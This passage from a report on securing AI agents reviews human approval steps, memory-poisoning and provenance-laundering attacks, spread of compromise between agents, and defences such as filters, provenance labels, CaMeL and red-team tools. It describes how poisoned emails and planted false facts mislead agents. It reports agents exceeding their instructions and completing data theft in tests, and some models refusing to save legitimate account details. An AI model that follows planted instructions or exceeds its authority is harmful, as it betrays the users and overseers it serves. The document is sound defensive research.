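Published figures allow an estimate of the effect on a reviewer's workload. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and classified 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, 80 of OpenAI's 10,000 actions would be irreversible. Suppose all 80 are among the 720 that leave the sandbox, and that ten of the 720 are harmful, eight of them irreversibly. The table uses the decision times and approval rates from Hossain and colleagues' shortest and best-performing screens.

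| | Ask about all 720, short description | Ask about the 80 irreversible, short description | Ask about the 80 irreversible, combined effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | 3 h 16 min | 22 min | 44 min |
| Irreversible harmful actions that go ahead, of 8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Reversible harmful actions that go ahead, of 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Sorting alone saves almost three hours but lets slightly more harm through, because nobody checks the reversible actions. The improvement comes from spending some of the saved time on a better screen. A reviewer who spent the original 3 hours and 16 minutes on the 80 irreversible actions would have nearly two and a half minutes for each.

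People might also pay more attention when they see fewer requests. The decline in refusals among Anthropic's testers suggests this, but Yan's results don't support it. People who saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer forwarded approved 46% of those that went beyond the task, compared with 40% for people who saw all 18 actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's study doesn't show what would happen with hundreds.

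The 0.8% figure probably understates how often many assistants would need approval. Claude classified each call without seeing the whole task, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An assistant that sends email all day takes irreversible actions much more often. Some actions are also harder to reverse than they look. A user can easily delete a poisoned memory entry, but MemoryDojo showed that the agent may already have acted on it and saved new copies. A developer who exempted memory changes from approval because they seem easy to undo would leave memory poisoning without a human check.

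Asking users early can also prevent some time-consuming mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with intermediate checks, which were placed using a model that balances the time spent confirming against the time needed to redo faulty work. Intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.54%, and 39 of 48 participants preferred them. The agents made ordinary errors, with no attacker involved, so the study supports earlier checks more as a way to save work than as a security measure.

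### Watching the number of requests

Finally, Microsoft recommends monitoring how often an agent asks for approval and looking for unusual patterns. If people refuse fewer dangerous commands as requests increase, a sudden rise in requests is a security problem even when each one looks ordinary. Software that detected a rise could pause the agent or bring in a second reviewer.

As a related safeguard, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This draws attention to an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions. Microsoft has not published measurements of how well such monitoring detects attacks or how many false alarms it raises.

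A low number of approval requests can also be a warning sign, because users may have turned them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using a rule that let Codex run any command starting with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference and stop asking.

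Some users who approve fewer actions supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it instead. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. This kind of supervision can work when an agent drifts slowly off course, but it is much less useful when the agent can send a file or delete a database in seconds.

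### An essential last check, or misplaced blame

Defenders of human approval argue that some decisions need a person who knows what the user wants and can take responsibility for the result. Garcia notes that he must personally sign off on audits, whatever his agents have checked. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite its testers' poor results. Its automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, a mistake the user could have corrected immediately.

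Critics answer that an approval step can shift the blame to someone who had no real chance to judge the request. The record will show that the person agreed, but not whether they had already answered dozens of requests that day or could read the command. Michael and Roesner argue that commercial agents give an "appearance" of control while reducing users' actual control. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious task, and Claude completed the data theft in 24 of 25 repeats. The employee believed the task was legitimate, so they would probably have approved it if asked again. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

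In Hossain and colleagues' study, a better screen cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%, which supports the argument that the worst results come from badly designed approval steps. But people still approved nearly one in four unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, and people who have seen hundreds of harmless ones are likely to catch a smaller share of the harmful ones.

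Critics of human approval are more convincing about routine technical permissions, where people see many requests and often cannot judge them. Approval is easier to defend for a few irreversible actions that depend on the user's wishes, such as whether to pay a particular supplier. Even for these actions, the developer decides what the reviewer sees and how often, and should share responsibility when the reviewer approves something harmful. Microsoft's testers also completed some attacks without any human action, so no reviewer was responsible for those.

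## Defences for memory, messages and actions

Human approval is usually the last check before an agent acts. Other defences apply earlier, when the agent saves or retrieves a memory, receives a message or chooses a tool. Others help repair the damage afterwards. Researchers have tested the memory defences most, but rarely against adaptive attacks.

### What current models save

The model is often the first line of defence, because it decides what to save. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models in late November 2026, each acting as a simulated back-office assistant that paid invoices and kept contact details for invented companies. Across 60 sessions, the assistant read documents containing planted items. Some were direct orders, and others were plain statements that a detail had changed.

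The five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saved something from 34 of 290 blunt documents (12%), but from 132 of 250 plain ones (53%). Current models therefore seem much better at rejecting text that sounds like a command than at questioning a false fact. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash similarly refused fake administrator commands but helped write the attacker's rulebook.

With no defence around the model, planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, 28% for GPT-6.1 Terra, 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025. Caution also kept some models from saving legitimate information. Haiku saved only three of eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, and GPT-6 Luna saved none. Motwani used fixed, simple attack texts, so a determined attacker would probably do better against all six models.

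### Filters and save policies

Developers can add a filter that checks documents for attacks before the agent reads them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four such filters with MPBench, a June 2026 benchmark of 3,240 attacks. The benchmark distinguishes four ways an agent writes to memory. The agent may follow a direct instruction to save something, or a standing instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems relevant. It may also summarise its history when the context fills up or a session ends, which developers call compaction, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

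The researchers ran six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often the planted content reached memory and how often stored content then influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the last two columns of the table.

| Attack | Channel | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, Hermes | Stored and later used, OpenClaw | Stored and later used, Hermes |
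|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to save something | Instruction | 18% | 43% | 8% | 37% |
| An order that waits for a likely reply from the user | Instruction | 68% | 76% | 9% | 70% |
| A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | Compaction | 45% | 85% | 5% | 59% |
| A false fact that fits the save policy | Standing policy | 8% | 64.5% | 0.5% | 27% |
| A false record of a past success | Standing policy | 32% | 73% | 4% | 26% |
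| A task that teaches a harmful procedure | Procedure | Not applicable | 58% | Not applicable | 36% |

On average, 34% of the attacks reached memory in OpenClaw and 67% in Hermes, which saves more freely. PromptArmor, which has a large language model read each input, was the best of the four filters. It caught 68% of the attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or triggers, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. PIGuard caught 38% with almost no false alarms. CommandSans caught 52% and DataFilter 23%, and each flagged about half of the harmless inputs.

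The researchers adapted three of the filters to memory attacks, but none then beat PromptArmor's original detection rate of 68%. The paper calls the gain insignificant, which slightly understates the improvement in CommandSans, whose false alarm rate fell from 45% to 9% while its detection rate rose to 61%. The attacks were static, and the researchers did not measure how the filters affected task completion.

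Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a defence that evaluates each candidate memory by its source and likely effects. They sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to five memory systems, including A-MEM, Mem0 and Letta, with four models. Without a defence, about 98% of the attacks reached memory, and planted memories changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

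Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three save policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen at retrieval. Under the middle policy, a language model scores each memory from 0 to 1, and ordinary software combines the scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for a contact detail and 0 for a fact.

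Suppose an outsider's email falsely says that a colleague has a new address. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model considers the address essential but gives it no trust, its usefulness is 0.6, and the software saves it. Scoring like this may be why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of attacks with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

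The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the attack has misled the first model. On average, 15% of attacks got past it with three of the models, but 77% did with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the format. When the retrieval screen was added, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish with those three models, and about 20% with Llama.

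The defence made the agent only slightly less useful. For A-MEM, the answer-accuracy score either did not fall or fell by 0.01 to 0.04, and the agent mostly chose tools as well as before. The test simulated a five-day working week, so it gives little evidence about the useful memories a strict policy might discard over months. Torres and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, although an attacker who knew the checklist could write an email that scored well on it.

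### Labels that record where a memory came from

A provenance label records whether a memory came from the user, a trusted tool or an outside document. The software uses the label to limit which actions the memory can authorise, without having to judge whether the memory is true. This only works if the label stays attached when the agent rewrites the memory.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can launder a memory, making untrusted content appear trustworthy. The agent may summarise a web page, so that the summary looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat text that the attacker supplied. Or the attacker may plant the same claim in several places to create false agreement.

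Louck's defence labels every memory when the agent writes it. Anything derived from untrusted content, including summaries and tool outputs, keeps the untrusted label. An untrusted value, such as an account number, can lead to a payment only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user authorises that exact payment. Louck checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model and found no violation of the rule.

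In tests with eight models, most released in 2025, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time, both without a defence and when a model scored memories for trustworthiness. They succeeded 47% of the time when the software tracked which memories were derived from others. With Louck's defence, none succeeded in 192 trials of each kind of laundering. The agent also completed as many legitimate tasks as it did without the defence, but this count included only actions with enough independent support. A genuine new account number that arrives in a single email lacks that support, so the user would need to confirm it.

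Unusually, Louck tested an attacker who knew the defence. The attacker added forged corroboration to the untrusted text and failed every time. This was an easy case because the rule ignores whatever untrusted text says about itself. A stronger adaptive attacker would try to get a trusted source mislabelled or persuade the user to approve the payment, but Louck tested neither.

Motwani measured the drawbacks of such labels and tested whether models follow them without enforcement. In one condition, the model was shown each memory's label, but nothing enforced it. In the other, software also blocked untrusted memories from starting an action or supplying a value unless the user confirmed. The simulated user approved one in ten bad requests.

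| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: labels shown | Attack success: labels enforced | Tasks done without asking the user: no defence | Tasks done without asking the user: labels shown | Tasks done without asking the user: labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
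| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Visible labels alone were nearly enough to stop four models from using untrusted memories. However, GPT-6.1 Terra used an untrusted memory in 145 of 214 cases where it had nothing better. A developer who relied on labels could therefore lose the protection by switching models.

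The task figures come from runs without an attacker. The design of Motwani's test explains why all six models completed 86% of tasks without asking the user under enforcement. Each run included 105 requests with a known answer and 15 genuine facts from outside. The user had to confirm or supply each fact once, which accounts for the other 14% (15 ÷ 105). After that, the software treated the fact as the user's own statement. How often the assistant must ask the user therefore depends on how many outside facts it needs, not on how often it uses them.

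The more cautious models asked more questions when nobody enforced the labels. The memory system regularly merged entries on the same subject and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. A user's answer could therefore become untrusted, and the model would ask again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart solved this. Motwani cites a more extreme result from Zhan and colleagues, in which labelling merged memories by their least trusted source cut task success to about 5%.

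Asking the user to confirm actions also has the weaknesses of human approval. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might look for it in an email from the attacker. The tests also did not include attacks adapted to the defence.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a similar gate that relies on the platform's records instead of a memory's wording. Motwani reports that several small open models could still be misled when they had only readable labels, but that the gate still worked.

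### Ranking memories by source

A system can rank untrusted memories lower in search results instead of blocking them. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi helped to build. The test used plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These made up 1.2% of the stored memories but cut the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%. Aegis also screens content before saving it. The screen caught none of the 360 false statements, though it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test.

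Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and their trust level. With the original weights, an untrusted memory could outrank a trusted one if its similarity was at least 0.175 higher. The attacker could gain 0.32 in similarity by phrasing the false statement like the question, so the ranking gave no measurable protection.

Karunanidhi then increased the weight on trust, which raised the penalty for an untrusted memory to 0.245. Similarity could contribute at most 0.45, so an untrusted memory now needed a similarity lead of 0.54 (0.245 ÷ 0.45) to outrank a trusted one. Neither the attacker's memories nor useful outside information could reach that lead. When most untrusted memories were harmless and the answers came from trusted ones, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. When the answers came from untrusted sources, the search returned none of the needed memories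 for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

An attacker could exploit this too, since a defence that hides all outside information can make an assistant useless. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of search results for untrusted memories, but has not built this. Filtering by source can also make an assistant less useful. Motwani cites an experiment by Cerruti and colleagues in which it reduced unauthorised actions but also cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

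### Messages, tools and long sessions

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a credential when the developer sets it up, and attaching a verifiable identity to every message. This stops an outsider from posing as an agent, but it does not stop a compromised agent that has a genuine credential, as the four-agent pipeline showed.

Developers can also restrict what a message can contain. In the supplier example, the scheduling agent could return a date in a fixed format instead of a sentence. This would keep hidden instructions out of the message, but it would not prevent a false date. Agents that must explain a contract or summarise research need free text, so developers cannot apply this restriction to every message.

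Isolation limits what a compromised agent can reach. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, suggest that separate memories, separate permissions and monitoring of the connections between agents may stay effective longer than general prompt filters. They base this judgement on a literature review and did not test the measures against each other. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes one direct test, MemLeak, in which a shared memory returned one simulated user's entries to another. Splitting the store, filtering by owner or checking ownership after the search could each block this kind of leak. Because MemLeak tested leaks, it is only indirect evidence about poisoning.

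Other defences, such as INFA-Guard, monitor messages and isolate suspicious agents. Whether they work in time depends on what they can monitor and when they intervene. Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins describe SAIGuard in their review of multi-agent security. It predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and can block the message before delivery. Only 16 of the 44 evaluations in their review tested both an attack and a defence.

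Agents also take in text from the tools and plugins that developers install. Microsoft recommends keeping an inventory of these that includes prompt templates and tool descriptions, checking their signatures and origin, and scanning the descriptions for hidden instructions. Developers should also fix the version of each external tool description and monitor it for changes. The same precaution would have helped Ash, which saved a link to a rulebook that the attacker later edited. If the software had stored a fingerprint of the approved text, it could have detected the edit. The drawback is that someone has to review every legitimate update.

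For long sessions, Microsoft recommends recording where each part of the context came from, keeping retrieved text separate from trusted instructions, and limiting how much outside content can build up. Its testers found that most systems did not analyse behaviour across a whole session, which made early contamination hard to detect. These recommendations draw on a year of red-team work, but Microsoft gives no figures for how well they stop attacks or how many tasks they disrupt.

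### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is built on the assumption that any text a model reads may mislead it. Karunanidhi explains that CaMeL separates the plan for a task from the data it uses, and attaches permissions to each piece of data. Outside text can then change a value in the plan but cannot add a step.

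Suppose a manager asks the inbox assistant to find the order number in the supplier's latest email, look up the delivery date and send it to the supplier. The email also contains a hidden request for the customer list.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program with three tool calls, which fetch the email, look up the order and send a reply.
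2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as coming from outside.
3. A second model reads the email and extracts the order number. This model has no tools, so even if the hidden text misleads it, it cannot open the customer list.
4. The software looks up the delivery date. The result keeps a record of the data it depends on, including the untrusted order number.
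5. Before sending the reply, the software checks its policy on whether this recipient may receive this information. If the policy does not allow it, the software stops or asks the manager.

The attacker can still make the assistant send the wrong date by supplying a false order number. As Karunanidhi points out, controlling the plan does not help when an agent accepts false information as true.

In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also needs extra model calls, and someone has to write its policies. Tasks are hardest for it when the next step depends on what an email says. If the manager had just forwarded the email and told the assistant to deal with it, the planning model could not have chosen which tools to use.

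Later systems apply the same principle. FIDES tracks the trust level of information and enforces fixed rules on where it can go, and AgentCap, described earlier, checks where the details of each tool call came from. Motwani also describes PerMIT, which extends the approach to memory. A model without tools reads outside content, and the software releases an untrusted value only after someone has confirmed that exact value. Motwani reports that Kolluri and colleagues measure the burden of such policies by the number of approvals a task requires, which is sensible because people handle many requests poorly.

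Memory is a weak point for a design that protects only one session. If the software loses the label marking the order number as outside data when it saves the number, the planning model may later treat it as trusted. Louck tested a stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES that assumed stored memories were clean. Direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time and laundered attacks 68%, the same rates as with no defence. Because Louck built the stand-in, these figures show the effect of that assumption, not how CaMeL and FIDES would perform if they kept their labels in memory.

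### Repairing memory after an attack

A defence that blocks one route of attack may leave another open. A malicious instruction can enter in an email, persist in memory and gain authority when one agent delegates work to another. Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins conclude that the main challenges in defending multi-agent systems are closing such paths from end to end and recovering after an attack has succeeded. Stopping an attack from spreading further does not remove poisoned files, memories or permissions that other agents have already received.

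Recovery begins with finding everything that came from the poisoned entry. In Motwani's test, the software tried to remove every planted document's influence at the end of each run. Without provenance labels, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that agents had saved remained, because their notes did not record the source. With labels, the software removed them all. The labels covered whole sessions, so the cleanup would also have removed genuine facts from the same session. Motwani did not count how many useful memories were lost.

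The survey of long-term memory describes a system called LinEra, in which deleting a source also makes everything derived from it unreadable. Researchers deleted 1% of the turns in ten long conversations. When each memory summarised a whole session, this erased 73% of the derived memories and lowered the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8. When each memory covered only four turns, it erased 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Developers can therefore lose much less in a later cleanup by storing memories in smaller pieces.

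Deleting only the original source may do little. The survey also reports an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new skills from harmful ones. Removing the original harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants restored more, but not all of it. The researchers knew exactly which skills were descendants, but a developer cleaning up after a real attack might not.

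Restoring an old copy of the whole memory avoids having to trace each entry. But it removes everything useful the agent has learned since, and it could bring back information a user has asked the system to delete. ChronoMem, another system in the survey, restores earlier versions of a memory and checks that the agent's behaviour matches the restored version. It does not cover effects outside the memory. Rolling back memory cannot recall an email or recover a payment, so an investigator also needs a log of what the agent did while the memory was poisoned.

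A more selective method traces which actions depended on the bad entry and repeats only those steps. In tests that the survey describes, it improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but the fault sometimes returned. These studies mostly measured whether a repair worked after a known fault. They do not show how an attacker who expected a cleanup might hide copies of the bad entry from it.

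### Testing one's own system

A team can test its agent by following an attack through the same stages. For the inbox assistant, testers would send a poisoned email, end the session and inspect the memory. In a new session, they would make a related request and check the tool calls, since the assistant's answer may not mention what it did. They would then delete the entry and repeat the request. They would also run the same tasks without an attack to measure how much legitimate work the defences block.

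A red team can reveal a problem with one successful attack, but it needs many runs to be confident that an attack rarely works. If an attack works 5% of the time, the chance that it fails in all of n independent runs is 0.95ⁿ, so a team would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, an open-source tool from May 2026 that lets engineers write scenarios like these as ordinary software tests. A small adapter connects each test to the agent, and the test checks what the agent did. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, RAMPART can run the tests whenever someone changes the code. So a team would notice if a new system prompt made the assistant search its memory more often and brought back an old vulnerability, as happened in Microsoft's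 2025 experiment.

RAMPART builds on PyRIT, an older Microsoft tool that security researchers use to probe finished systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT is good at automating long adversarial conversations, scoring the answers and keeping records. But it does not itself run an agent's tools or model its permissions and memory. A test might show that a model agrees to use administrator rights, but not whether the surrounding system would allow this. PyRIT also had no official library of attacks, so teams had to write or collect their own.

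Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone will miss attacks that bypass approval or exploit trust between agents. Its testers often began their most damaging attacks by finding out how a system worked, in many cases just by asking it. A team can start its own tests the same way, by asking the agent which tools it has and which actions need approval.

Fixed tests become less informative once developers have tuned a defence to pass them, so someone who knows the defence should also try to beat it. The team should add any successful attack to the automated tests. Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins recommend stating what each success rate counts, such as messages, agents or whole runs, and recording how far an attack got before something stopped it.

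### Defences against the three failures

In the table, "Tested" means an experiment measured the defence's effect on that failure, even if the defence did badly. "Argued" means the case for the defence rests on reasoning or red-team experience. A dash means the defence does not directly address the failure.

| Defence | Memory poisoning | Spread between agents | Failed human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
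| Filters for malicious text | Tested: at best 68% caught in MPBench, and none of Karunanidhi's false statements | Argued: could catch obvious instructions in messages | — |
| Save policy and retrieval screen | Tested: under 12% of attacks succeeded with three of four models | — | — |
| Enforced provenance labels | Tested: 0% to 5% success in Motwani's runs, none in Louck's | Argued: labels would have to travel with each message | Tested with a simulated user only: careless approval let some attacks through |
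| Ranking by source | Tested: too weak at one setting, hid useful evidence at another | — | — |
| Signed messages and verified identity | Argued: helps to label sources correctly | Tested: stopped most outside injections, but not a compromised agent with a key | Argued: could confirm who approved |
| Fixed message formats and isolation | Argued: limits which memories an agent can reach | Argued: leaves less room for instructions to travel | — |
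| Detecting and replacing infected agents | — | Tested: INFA-Guard greatly reduced attacks, after at least one round of messages | — |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Tested within one session; argued for later sessions | Argued: a message could change data but not the plan | Argued: fewer actions would need approval |
| Policy checks on tool calls | Argued: would block some actions that a bad memory suggests | Tested: stopped every unsafe action in the four-agent pipeline | Argued: limits the harm from a mistaken approval |
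| Clearer approval screens | — | — | Tested: unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24% |
| Checks on plugins and limits on sessions | Argued: fewer routes for planted text | Argued: fewer shared sources of compromise | — |
| Tracing, deletion and rollback | Tested: removed all planted items when labels survived | Argued: every affected agent would need cleaning | Argued: can restore memory but not undo outside actions |
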